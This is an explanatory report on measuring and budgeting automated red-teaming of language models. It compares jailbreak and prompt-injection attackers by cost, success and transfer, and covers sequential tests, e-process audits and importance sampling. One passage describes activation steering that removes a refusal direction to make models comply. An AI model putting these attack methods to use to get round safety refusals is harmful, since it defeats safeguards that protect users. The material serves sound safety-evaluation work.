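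Judging made up 54% and 72% of the cost of the two AutoRISE runs because three judges read every attempt and reply. AutoRISE's cost breakdown doesn't list the coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, although the equivalent item made up most of PIMiner's bill. Nearly all of AgenticRed's cost was for renting three GPUs for 120 hours each, while GPT-5's design work cost about $10. The estimate is an upper bound because the GPUs also served other users.

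Once an attack strategy exists, the number of queries it needs per success on a new target varies widely. The AgenticRed system developed on Llama 2 7B needed an average of 94 queries per success on GPT-5.1 and 957 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another system, developed on Qwen3-8B, needed 55 per success on Sonnet, about one-seventeenth as many, though it succeeded on 54% of requests compared with the first system's 60%.

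### Why cost per success doesn't compare across papers

The papers differ in how they count costs, such as those of the coding agent and the subscription, and in which targets they attack. In AutoRISE's frontier run, each sample cost half as much as in the standard run, probably because refusals are short. But each success cost four times as much, because only 5% of samples succeeded, compared with 43% in the standard run.

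The choice of judge can also affect the reported cost per success. Gautam and colleagues first used the StrongREJECT scoring instructions and found that, on average across three human-labelled datasets, only 66.5% of the flagged answers were harmful. Their own instructions raised this to 91.3%. With StrongREJECT's, the same run would probably have reported more successes at a lower cost each. AgenticRed's judge matched human graders on most successes, but it also counted as successes a quarter of the answers they considered failed attacks.

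Papers also count successes in different units. AutoRISE counts every successful prompt, so ten prompts for similar requests can count as ten successes, whereas AgenticRed's success rate counts each request once.

Many recorded successes also don't repeat. When Gautam and colleagues resent successful frontier prompts, about 29% worked on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. This is expected when a search keeps any prompt that works once, since many of those prompts rarely work and succeeded by chance. Dividing the $0.29 cost per recorded success by these rates gives $0.67 to $1.00 per success that can be reproduced on a single new attempt.

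### Budgets that count every token

A fairer comparison gives every attacker the same token budget and counts all of its work against that budget. *Learning to Coordinate* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave each of seven attackers 8 million tokens per run, counting everything that the attacker, the target and the judge read or wrote. Each attacker ran three times on each of 159 harmful requests. The paper's own system, L2C, has a trained controller that reorganises a team of agents during the attack and can stop reorganising it.

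These are the results for five of the attackers against Llama 3.1 70B:

| Attacker | Success rate | Tokens per run | Target queries per run | Tokens for preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 68.5% | 2.45 million | 18.4 | 0 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 79.0% | 3.85 million | 13.8 | 6.8 billion |
| AgenticRed | 82.5% | 5.60 million | 11.5 | 18.5 billion |
| EvoSynth | 83.1% | 5.20 million | 10.8 | 15.2 billion |
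| L2C | 84.5% | 3.35 million | 7.6 | 12.4 billion |

PAIR used the most target queries but the fewest tokens. The target model accounted for only 7% of PAIR's tokens and 3% of L2C's, so a paper that reports only target queries can leave out nearly all the tokens used. PAIR also used fewer tokens per success than L2C, 3.6 million against 4.0 million, but it did not reach a 75% success rate at any budget tested. L2C needed the fewest tokens to reach that rate, an average of 2.4 million per run, followed by AutoRedTeamer with 3.3 million.

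Xing and colleagues apply the same kind of break-even formula to preparation. L2C took 5.6 billion more tokens to prepare than AutoRedTeamer and saves 0.5 million per run, so its total token use is lower after 11,200 runs. If both only have to reach 75%, the break-even point is about 6,200 runs. Counting only tokens, L2C never breaks even with PAIR. The main experiments used one L2C controller for 2,862 runs, so preparation added 4.3 million tokens per run, more than an average run itself used. That figure excludes another 18.5 GPU-hours of training.

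However, training an attacker can be worth the compute within a single large benchmark. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared prompt-injection attackers on 949 scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, giving each roughly the same GPU time, including training. An attacker called CtH, trained by reinforcement learning for an estimated 78 GPU-hours or more, had time for only 41 attempts per scenario but succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios. The most successful version of the paper's own untrained attacker, also called AutoPI, made up to 601 attempts per scenario and reached 68.2%, using three quarters of the compute. PIMiner reached 57.3% with 32 attempts.

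### What a high success rate leaves out

An attacker rewarded for success tends to repeat whatever works. More than 99% of CtH's successes had one technique in common. A version of AutoPI that works through a catalogue of techniques succeeded in about half as many scenarios as CtH, but its successes covered 31 of the catalogue's 34 techniques, compared with 21 for CtH. This measure favours AutoPI because AutoPI writes its attacks from the same catalogue. The tests also differed in length, with CtH's successes coming from the longer one. With 98 successes from each attacker, the gap narrowed to 22.9 techniques for AutoPI and 16.5 for CtH.

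Repetition also affects the larger systems. When Wallace and colleagues trained early attackers against one defending model, the attackers often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders made the attacks more varied. AgenticRed's designs for Llama 2 7B used the same two components in all ten generations.

A developer who trains a model on such attacks may fix one weakness and leave the others. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which training a defence on attacks clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen type of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

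Attacks also often transfer badly. On Claude Haiku 5.5, CtH and PIMiner each succeeded in five of 97 scenarios and AutoPI in six, while a single fixed attack succeeded in four. Hundreds of attempts per scenario therefore produced one or two more successes than the fixed attack. AutoPI's reported lead of 20% to 50% over the other adaptive attackers on this model is also a difference of one or two scenarios.

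AutoRISE produces a fixed set of 200 prompts that costs $1 to $3 to run on another model. The set from the standard run succeeded 88% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini, 21% on Grok 4 and 3% on GPT-5.2. The frontier set transferred more evenly, succeeding 41% to 45% of the time on three models from other companies, but only 8.5% on GPT-5.2. A low score from a replayed set may just mean that the prompts suit a different model. AgenticRed's systems adapt to the target's replies, which probably helps explain why one of them succeeded on every request to GPT-5.1 without retuning.

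Because of these differences, reporting a model's attack success rate without naming the attacker is misleading. In AgenticRed's comparison, success rates on GPT-5.1 ranged from 15.5% to 100% depending on the attacker, though AgenticRed took the other attackers' results from an earlier paper. Even a capable attacker can overlook a technique it could have used. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique.

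The zero-failure bound doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker's separate attempts, but a tester can apply it to whole runs if each run starts fresh, has a fixed token limit, and counts as one sample. If the attacker fails in all 299 independent runs on randomly chosen cases, the tester can be 95% confident that it succeeds in fewer than 1% of runs. This bound applies only to the attacker tested. With a limit of 8 million tokens per run, 299 unsuccessful runs could use about 2.4 billion tokens, since a run that finds nothing normally continues until it reaches the limit. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), 15 experiments with self-evolving attacks on search agents took 345 hours and used 1.48 billion tokens.

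### Automated attackers and human red teams

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human contestants using scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025. They removed the contestants' attack text and had models write new attacks against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the contestants when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and better when it could test its attacks first. GPT-Red did better still, far outperforming the contestants.

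The contest had fixed the goals and the places where an attacker could insert text, so the experiment tested only part of a red team's work. The researchers caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The comparison also didn't give people and models equal budgets, so it can't show which finds more failures per dollar.

PIMiner's comparison with people is weaker. On its first attempt, it succeeded in six of 21 scenarios (28.6%) on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while human attackers averaged 1.0% in the published contest results. But PIMiner had already practised on that model with other scenarios from the same benchmark, and the human average presumably includes beginners and exploratory attempts.

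Recorded human attacks also go out of date. None of the attacks in the contest dataset worked on GPT-5.6, apart from one that the judge had misgraded, but GPT-Red succeeded just under 4% of the time when it attacked the model with new attempts. People might also have found new attacks if they had been able to adapt to GPT-5.6. For a fixed list of scenarios, the evidence favours automated attackers, which can also repeat the work on every new version. Expensive human hours are probably better spent choosing the scenarios.

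### Choosing an attacker from a pilot

A tester with two attacker models has to choose between a few good probes and many cheap ones. Jones and colleagues tried to predict the better choice from a pilot. They wanted to find the single query most likely to produce a particular harmful text, and they could generate queries with either Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assumed that a Sonnet query cost 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku query. At 10 times the cost, a budget for 50,000 Haiku queries would buy 5,000 Sonnet queries.

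One study took 100 to 1,000 queries from each attacker model, forecast how the highest probability of eliciting the target behaviour would grow with more queries, and chose the model with the better forecast for the available budget. In one example, Sonnet's best query was more effective and improved faster as queries were added, but Haiku was correctly forecast to do better because it could generate ten times as many queries for the same money.

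Across 223 combinations of pilot size, budget and price, the forecast identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two models' true results differed by more than a factor of 100, so the forecast is most useful when the wrong choice would make a large difference to the results.

These figures don't deduct the pilot from the budget. If Sonnet's price is ten times Haiku's, a pilot of 1,000 queries from each costs as much as 11,000 Haiku queries, or 22% of a 50,000-query budget. A pilot of 100 from each costs about 2%. At a hundredfold price difference, the pilot cost slightly more than the whole search in some of the tested combinations. The winning model's pilot queries still count towards the search, so a tester loses only the money spent on the other model's queries. If Haiku wins, that is most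 of the pilot's cost.

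## Sequential tests that decide when to stop sampling

Even with a good attacker and well-chosen probes, a red team can waste samples on questions it has already answered. If a probe fails three times in the first five of 299 planned samples, the tester can conclude that its failure probability is above 1% without running the other 294. A *sequential test* lets the tester check the results after every sample and stop once they are clear enough. It requires different statistical methods from an ordinary test, which assumes that the tester fixed the number of samples in advance.

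### Why repeated checking misleads

A p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as the observed ones if some starting hypothesis (the *null hypothesis*) were true. If the null hypothesis is that a probe fails at least 1% of the time, a tester who declares the probe safe once the p-value drops to 5% will do so at 299 samples with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two, the same points as in the fixed tests. Each of those tests is sound only if the tester chose it before sampling.

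A tester who checks after every sample and continues after a failure gets all three chances to pass the probe. A probe that fails exactly 1% of the time then has a 9.3% chance of passing by sample 628, nearly twice the intended 5%. Sampling past 628 adds more chances. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) points out that a tester willing to sample indefinitely will typically get a p-value below 5% eventually, even when the null hypothesis is true.

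*Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) explains why continuous monitoring can only increase the false positive rate. A tester who monitors continuously reaches every false conclusion that a single check at the end would, plus those where the data crossed the significance threshold early and later drifted back.

In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023), Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparisons between two options with the same 10% response rate. When they checked an ordinary test repeatedly, the share of comparisons that falsely showed a difference climbed towards 100%. They also analysed 2,089 real experiments by Adobe's customers. In 308 of them, about 15%, the ordinary test with repeated checks found an effect and a method designed for continuous monitoring did not. Some of those effects may be real, since the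 continuous monitoring method is slower to reach a conclusion.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a test that allows a check after every sample. For one probe it works like this:

1. The tester picks an unacceptable failure probability, such as 1%, and a good one, such as 0.1%. The tester also picks the error rates to allow, here 5% in each direction.
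2. A running ratio starts at 1. After each sample, the tester multiplies it by the probability of that result at 1%, divided by its probability at 0.1%. A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.01/0.001 = 10. A clean sample multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991.
3. If the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, the tester declares the probe bad. If it falls to 1/19, the tester declares it good. Otherwise the tester draws another sample.

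A probe that fails 30% of the time is settled at its second failure. Two failures multiply the ratio by 100, and the few clean samples around them barely reduce it. The second failure arrives after 2/0.3 samples on average, or about seven. A probe that never fails takes much longer, because each clean sample is such weak evidence:

n = ln 19 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.944/0.00905 ≈ 326.

That is 27 more samples than the 299 of the fixed zero-failure test. The table gives approximate averages for other probes.

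| True failure probability | Usual verdict | Average number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Bad | 7 |
| 1% | Bad | 250 |
| 0.4% | Either, about equally often | More than 500 |
| 0.1% | Good | 410 |
| 0 | Good | 326 |

The number of samples saved therefore depends on how many probes the model sometimes fails. If it fails 900 of 1,000 probes 30% of the time and never fails the other 100, Wald's test uses about 39,000 samples, while drawing 299 from every probe uses 299,000. If it fails only 100 of the probes at that rate and never fails the rest, Wald's test uses about 294,000 samples, a saving of less than 2%.

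No test could pass the clean probes with far fewer samples. A probe with a 1% failure probability produces 298 clean samples in a row slightly more than 5% of the time, so any test that passed a probe after 298 clean samples would exceed its 5% error limit.

The zero-failure test can also save samples on bad probes, because the tester can stop at the first failure, when the probe can no longer pass. Wald's test is more useful for probes that fail occasionally but rarely enough to be acceptable. A probe with a failure probability of 0.1% passes Wald's test about 98% of the time, and the test uses about 410 samples on average. The fixed test with similar reliability, which allows two failures, needs 628 samples.

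Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that if the true rate is one of the two the tester picked, no test with equally low error rates needs fewer samples on average than Wald's. When both outcomes are common, Wald's test saves many samples whichever of the two rates is true. In an example by Ramdas and Wang, telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time takes 280 tosses with a fixed test and about 138 on average with Wald's, whichever coin it is. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies the test to software agents, calculates that distinguishing a 90% pass rate from an 80% one takes 109 runs with a fixed test. Wald's test takes an average of about 52 runs if the agent's pass rate is still 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%.

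### Practical problems with stopping early

Wald's limits of 19 and 1/19 are approximations, and in the example a probe with a failure probability of 1% passes about 5.1% of the time. Ramdas and Wang use slightly stricter limits of 20 and 1/20 in their coin example, which keep both error rates below 5%. With those limits, a clean probe needs 332 samples.

Stopping early also distorts the estimated failure rate. If a probe fails 30% of the time, a tester who stops at the second failure and divides two by the number of samples will report about 41% on average, because two failures that come early by chance end the test before clean samples can lower the estimate. The verdict is still valid, but a tester who wants the rate has to correct for the stopping rule or draw fresh samples.

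False alarms from the judge are expensive because each flagged sample multiplies the ratio by 10, and undoing that takes about 254 clean samples. At 2.5 cents each, those samples cost more than the $5 for an expert to check the flag. For agents, the check costs far less than the extra runs, so it makes sense to confirm each flag before updating the ratio.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) lists other drawbacks. Some sequential methods assume independent samples, and methods without that assumption usually need more samples. Two testers using the same method on the same model can also stop at different points, which makes results harder to reproduce.

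### Testing as betting

Wald's test compares two specified failure probabilities. An *e-process* extends the idea to more flexible tests, in which the tester can change the bet, or even the probe, during sampling.

An e-process behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a hypothesis, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis were true. The gambler can't borrow, so the money never goes below zero. If the hypothesis is true, no rule for when to stop can make the expected amount more than $1. Any running measure that starts at 1, never goes negative and has this property is an e-process. A large value is evidence against the hypothesis because it would be unlikely if the hypothesis were true.

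By *Ville's inequality*, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the gambler's threshold is $20. If the gambler had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, stopping at that point would give an expected amount above $1, which the definition rules out. The bound holds no matter how often anyone looks at the running value (*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, 2026).

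Suppose the hypothesis is that a probe fails at most 1% of the time, and the gambler bets that it really fails 10% of the time. A failure multiplies the money by 0.10/0.01 = 10, and a clean sample multiplies it by 0.90/0.99 = 0.909. At a true rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909 = 1, so the bet is fair. At lower rates the gambler loses on average. Here is a short run:

| Sample | Result | Multiplier | Money |
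|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $1.00 |
| 1 | Clean | 0.909 | $0.91 |
| 2 | Clean | 0.909 | $0.83 |
| 3 | Failure | 10 | $8.26 |
| 4 | Clean | 0.909 | $7.51 |
| 5 | Failure | 10 | $75.13 |

The money passes $20 at the fifth sample, so the tester can stop and conclude at the 5% level that the probe fails more than 1% of the time.

To show that a probe is safe, the gambler bets against the hypothesis that it fails at least 1% of the time. The boldest bet is that it never fails. Each clean sample then multiplies the money by 1/0.99, and a single failure loses everything. The money reaches $20 after 299 clean samples, so this bet is equivalent to the zero-failure test. If the gambler instead bets on a failure probability of 0.1%, a failure loses only 90% of the money. With no failures, reaching $20 then takes 332 samples, 33 more than with the boldest bet, but the gambler can keep betting after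 a failure.

The gambler can also split the money between bets, because a weighted average of e-processes is another e-process. With half the money on each of these two bets, the gambler reaches $20 after 313 samples without a failure, and still has some money left to bet if a failure occurs.

### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* gives a range of plausible failure rates after every sample. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one planned sample size. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that every interval contains it. The tester builds one by running a separate e-process against each possible failure rate and dropping a rate once its e-process reaches 20. The remaining rates form the current interval.

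This flexibility usually makes the intervals wider. Maharaj and colleagues found that their version needed two to three times as many samples as a fixed test to detect a difference equally reliably, if the fixed test had been planned around the right size of difference. Their version is also only approximately valid, and the approximation is better in large samples, so it is a poor fit for a probe that has failed once or twice.

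The choice of method matters even more when failures are rare. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses a confidence sequence to check whether a model's rate of invalid answers to a particular question is below a limit. After n samples with an observed rate r, the upper end of the interval is

r + √(ln(2·log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the allowed error. Questions with a rate far above the limit are rejected quickly, while those close to it need many samples. But the formula treats a rate near zero as if it were as noisy as a rate near 50%. With no failures and δ = 5%, it takes about 32,000 samples to bring the upper end below 1%. The bet on a failure probability of 0.1% excludes 1% after 332. A tester who uses a general-purpose confidence sequence for rare failures could therefore spend about 100 times as much as necessary.

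### Auditing with probes chosen along the way

Red teams rarely sample one fixed probe. They look at what has failed so far and choose the next probe accordingly. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-processes to work out what such a search can prove. They define a failure mode as a subgroup of inputs that makes up at least some minimum share of the population, 5% in their experiments, and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. The audit tests two hypotheses side by side:

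- **The model's null** is that no sizeable subgroup scores below the threshold. Rejecting it means that the audit has found a failure mode.
- **The auditor's null** is that this auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m observations, and from then on keep choosing subgroups that score below the threshold. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

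At each step the auditor chooses a subgroup, draws an input from it and bets on the result. If the null hypothesis for the model is true, every subgroup the auditor can choose meets the threshold, so no way of choosing subgroups makes the bets profitable on average. The 5% error limit therefore holds even if the auditor didn't plan the search in advance.

An audit can find a failure quickly, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test has more than a 5% chance of passing a good system before observation m, when the budget runs out. Until then, the results can't rule out that the auditor is about to find a failure, so the test of the auditor's null starts only at observation m.

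The main experiment used 448 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark and simulated a system's right and wrong answers, so that the location of the failures was known. The threshold was 85% accuracy, and in the worst case the system's accuracy in chemistry was 25% to 40%. The experiment repeated each set-up 100 times with up to 250 observations.

An auditor given the location of the failure could detect it after 15 to 25 observations. The adaptive auditor needed more because it had to find where the system was weak. It did best with an e-process that adjusted its bets to the failure rate seen so far. Because the auditor's early choices were mostly exploration, the e-process also spread its bets over different possible starting times. Auditors with a plan fixed in advance found fewer failures and often passed flawed systems.

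A second experiment used real data from a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human experts on 88% of 2,268 items overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor was not given these scores, but it learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. A third test, on bird photographs with simulated scores, gave similar results.

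Zhou and colleagues report that an audit can reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. With the budget of 40 in their main experiments, the only conclusion possible that early is that the system failed, because passing would take at least 19 correct answers in a row from observation 40 onwards, even with the boldest bet.

These small numbers also depend on the threshold. A system that gets more than half of its chemistry questions wrong gives plenty of evidence in 20 tries. If the acceptable failure rate is 0.1% and a subgroup fails 1% of the time, an auditor who knows where to look would still need about 250 samples, as in Wald's test. To pass the audit, the system would need about 3,000 samples without a failure after the search budget had run out.

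### When a passed audit certifies the model

Passing an audit shows that one auditor's strategy failed to find a problem. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing also rules out any sizeable failure mode, but only as the budget grows without limit and only if the auditor is *asymptotically consistent*. An auditor is asymptotically consistent if, whenever a failing subgroup exists, its choices eventually settle on subgroups that score below the threshold.

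Some automated strategies are guaranteed to find the weak subgroup if they have enough data. For example, an auditor can sample inputs at random, fit a model that predicts where the system does badly, and improve the predictions as data accumulate until they are accurate everywhere. But this guarantee doesn't specify how much data is enough, and a red team has to stop at some point.

Real red teams may not have the property, because people return to techniques they know and run out of ideas. Trained attackers can have the same problem. One attacker in the AutoPI comparison used a single technique in more than 99% of its successes. If an attacker never tries a whole class of attacks, a larger budget won't help it find failures there.

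The definition of a failure mode also leaves out much of what red teams look for, because a jailbreak may depend on a kind of prompt that makes up far less than 5% of normal use, or that no user has sent yet. Lowering the minimum share to include such prompts would make the search much harder. When the auditor writes the inputs instead of drawing them from real use, nobody knows what share of real use they represent. Zhou and colleagues say that the conclusion then applies only to the population of inputs that the auditor's generator produces, which may be a biased version of the real one.

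They warn against claiming general robustness from a weak auditor's results, and leave measuring the auditor's quality to future work. Until somebody can measure it, a report of a passed audit should describe the attacker and its budget. Estimating how likely it is that unseen kinds of failure remain requires other methods.

### Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

A tester may want an estimate of a failure rate instead of a verdict. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes rules that stop when the evidence favours one hypothesis from rules that stop when an estimate is precise enough. Stopping on precision can raise the error rate, as repeatedly checking p-values can. In a simulation in *CELEUS* (2026), the earlier method Cer-Eval stopped when its 95% interval was narrow enough, and the interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

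CELEUS, the method the paper introduces, uses e-processes to avoid this. It starts with a fixed pool of test items and predicts the target's score on each one with little compute, usually by using a smaller model. It then obtains the true scores of selected items, favouring those where the prediction seems least reliable. It weights each result based on how likely the item was to be picked, so that the uneven selection doesn't skew the estimate towards difficult items. The tester stops when the interval is narrow enough, which meant 5 percentage points wide in the main experiments.

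The table gives the median number of items that needed a true score. The baseline is a standard e-process that picks items at random and makes no predictions.

| Test | Items in pool | Baseline | CELEUS | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News (topics of news articles) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |
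| RealToxicityPrompts (toxicity of generated text) | 99,442 | 745.5 | 529 | 29% |

A version of CELEUS that made no predictions and picked items at random still saved 37% to 46% in the first three tests, so much of the saving there doesn't come from the predictions. The toxicity result may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose one setting after trying five on the same data.

Only the toxicity test resembles red teaming. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters continued each prompt once, with greedy decoding, and a small classifier scored the text. The other three tests had fixed answers to check against. The researchers haven't tested CELEUS on human preference judgments, and none of their experiments involved jailbreaks, agents or repeated samples from the same prompt. The method assumes each item has one fixed score, so it doesn't measure how often a probe fails when the tester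 repeats it.

CELEUS reduces grading, but not necessarily sampling. In the first three tests, it used the target model's outputs on the whole pool to decide which items to grade. A red team doing the same would pay for every sample and save only on the judge. That works well if experts grade short answers at $5 each, but poorly if the samples are long agent runs and the judge is cheap. In the toxicity test, the smaller model's scores guided the selection, so a tester could generate the target's answers for only the selected items.

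The pool also has to be large if the tester wants to make a claim about the wider population the items came from. For such a claim, CELEUS widens its interval by an amount that depends only on the size of the pool. With 100,000 items, this adds about half a percentage point on each side. With 1,000 items, it adds 4.7 points on each side, so the interval is at least 9.4 points wide even if the tester grades every item. An interval 5 points wide is possible only with a pool of about 3,500 items or more, which is larger than most red teams have. A smaller pool can still support a claim about its own items.

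Even an interval 5 points wide is far too coarse for rare failures. It is wider than the average toxicity score in the last test (4.7%), and it couldn't distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 2%.

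## Importance sampling and splitting for rare failures

If a tester draws ordinary samples and learns only whether each one failed, ruling out a failure probability of 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples without a failure, under any stopping rule. Importance sampling and splitting can assess rarer failures because they use more information. Importance sampling draws from a different model that fails more often than the target model, then corrects the result using both models' token probabilities. Splitting draws from the target model but makes extra copies of partial outputs that seem likely to end in failure.

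### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Let P(y) be the probability that the target model produces output y, and let h(y) be 1 if the judge counts y as a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability p is the sum of P(y)h(y) over all possible outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y), the probability that another model produces y, gives

p = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y).

This is the average of h(y)P(y)/Q(y) over outputs drawn from the other model, the *proposal model*. The tester draws n samples from the proposal, gives each one the weight w = P(y)/Q(y), adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. To find the weight, the tester runs the finished output through the target and compares the probabilities the two models gave to its tokens. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, if the proposal can produce every failure that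 the target can.

Suppose the target fails once in 100,000 samples, and the proposal makes every failing output exactly 1,000 times as likely, so it fails 1% of the time. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001. In 9,900 samples from the proposal, the tester sees about 99 failures and estimates a failure rate of 99 × 0.001/9,900, or 1 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of 10%. Direct sampling from the target would need about ten million samples for the same precision.

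### Proposals that favour some failures

Real proposals make some failures much more likely than others. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show how this affects the variance. If the proposal's failure probability is r, the relative standard error is

√((1 − r + χ²)/(nr)).

The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failures, and is zero if the proposal raises them all by the same factor. If the proposal is the same as the target, r equals p, χ² is zero, and the formula becomes the one for direct sampling.

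Suppose the target in the example can fail in two ways, openly or in the form of a story, each with a probability of 1 in 200,000. The proposal makes open failures 1,999 times as likely and leaves the probability of story failures unchanged. It still fails 1,000 times as often as the target, but χ² is now about 499. Reaching a 10% relative standard error takes five million samples, only half as many as direct sampling needs.

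With 9,900 samples, there is a 95% chance that no harmful story appears. The estimate is then about 1 in 200,000, half the true value. In the other 5% of runs, a single story with a weight of 1 raises the estimate to more than ten times the true value. The estimate is unbiased because these errors cancel out on average, but a tester who runs the method once will usually get a figure that is too low.

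A common diagnostic is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which can be calculated over the failures. If 100 failures have equal weights, it is 100. If one has weight 1 and the other 99 have weight 0.001, it is 1.2, because a single failure determines nearly the whole estimate. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates χ² to both the effective sample size and the number of samples required. But the tester can calculate the effective sample size only from observed failures. In the run with no stories, all 99 or so failures have the same weight, so the diagnostic looks perfect even though the estimate is half the true value. Yang and colleagues warn that it can stay high no matter how badly the proposal neglects failures the tester hasn't seen.

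### Why long outputs are harder

The weight of an output is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences between the models compound. For an output of L tokens, the effective sample size is about e^(−0.01L) times the number of samples if the logarithms of the ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 (a typical difference between the models of about 10% per token).

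| Length of output | Effective share of samples | Effective size of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 3,700 |
| 300 tokens | 5% | 500 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.005% | Less than 1 |

An effective size below 1 means 10,000 samples are far too few. In a typical run at 1,000 tokens, about 20 of the 10,000 samples have half the total weight, and most of the others contribute almost nothing. This is called *weight collapse*.

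Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the method generally needs approximately e^D samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a failure probability p, D is the average of ln(P(y)/(p·Q(y))) over the failures that the target would produce, where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of output y under the target and the model being sampled. If the two models differ by a similar amount at every token, D grows in proportion to output length, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length.

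In the example with equal weights, P(y)/(p·Q(y)) is 100 for every failure, so the rule gives 100 samples, about enough to see one failure. With the uneven proposal, the ratio is 50 for open failures and 100,000 for stories. Averaging the logarithms gives about 2,200 samples, far too few to find a story that the proposal produces once in 200,000 samples. The full theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis allows for this spread around the average. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition. The number of samples has to be large compared with the ratio for practically every failure that the target would produce, which here means well over 100,000 samples.

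### A proposal built from the target

Angell and colleagues make their proposal by altering the target's internal activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model reads and writes. They compare the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of this direction as the model writes makes it more likely to comply. This technique, called *activation steering*, requires no training.

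Two further settings keep the proposal close to the target. First, the proposal mixes the steered model's probabilities with the target's at each token. If the target's share of the mix is α, the ratio for one token can't exceed 1/α. Second, the proposal uses this mix only for a set number of tokens at the start of the answer, and the target generates the rest. Every ratio after the switch is 1, so the length of the rest of the answer doesn't matter. This works well if the first few words largely determine whether the model complies.

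The ideal proposal would produce only the target's failures, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal p, so a single sample would give the exact answer, but nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p. Angell and colleagues look for the settings that come closest to it, as measured by the same divergence D that appears in Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule. They draw samples at random settings, weight each harmful one according to how likely the target is to write it, and choose the settings that make those weighted samples most probable. This *cross-entropy method* takes little compute because they can score every candidate setting with the same samples. They tuned on 10% of the 313 StrongREJECT questions, then used one proposal per model for all 313.

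For most questions in the comparison, 1,000 samples from the proposal gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the target. Angell and colleagues report an overall saving of 10 to 20 times, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in tests on two models with 20 leading questions for each. It helped most where the behaviour was rarest. The saving doesn't count the samples used for tuning, which matter less when one proposal is used for hundreds of questions.

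### Five in a trillion

Some of the estimates are far too low for direct sampling to confirm. Phi-4 has an estimated failure probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Seeing one such failure would take about 200 billion direct samples on average, which would cost $1 billion at half a cent each. Drawing 10,000 direct samples without a failure would only rule out rates more than 60 million times the estimate.

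The comparison with direct sampling can't show whether figures like this are right, because Angell and colleagues excluded every question with no failures in 10,000 direct samples. This removed 73% of the questions for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B, so the good agreement applies only to the remaining questions.

An estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² means the target would hardly ever write the harmful answers that the proposal wrote. But the target might also fail in a way that steering doesn't encourage. If that happened once in a million samples, 500 samples from the proposal could easily miss it, and the estimate would be 200,000 times too low. The judge's false alarms could be an example, since they count towards the rate that the method estimates.

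Other results for the same question also call for caution. One paraphrase raised the estimate for Phi-4 to 0.15%, 300 million times the estimate for the original wording. Wording might really matter that much, but the same jump would appear if the original estimate had missed a way the model can fail. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero for the original question and 14% for a paraphrase. Angell and colleagues checked the worst paraphrases with 200 direct samples each, and the results agreed with their estimates, which supports the high estimates but not the low ones.

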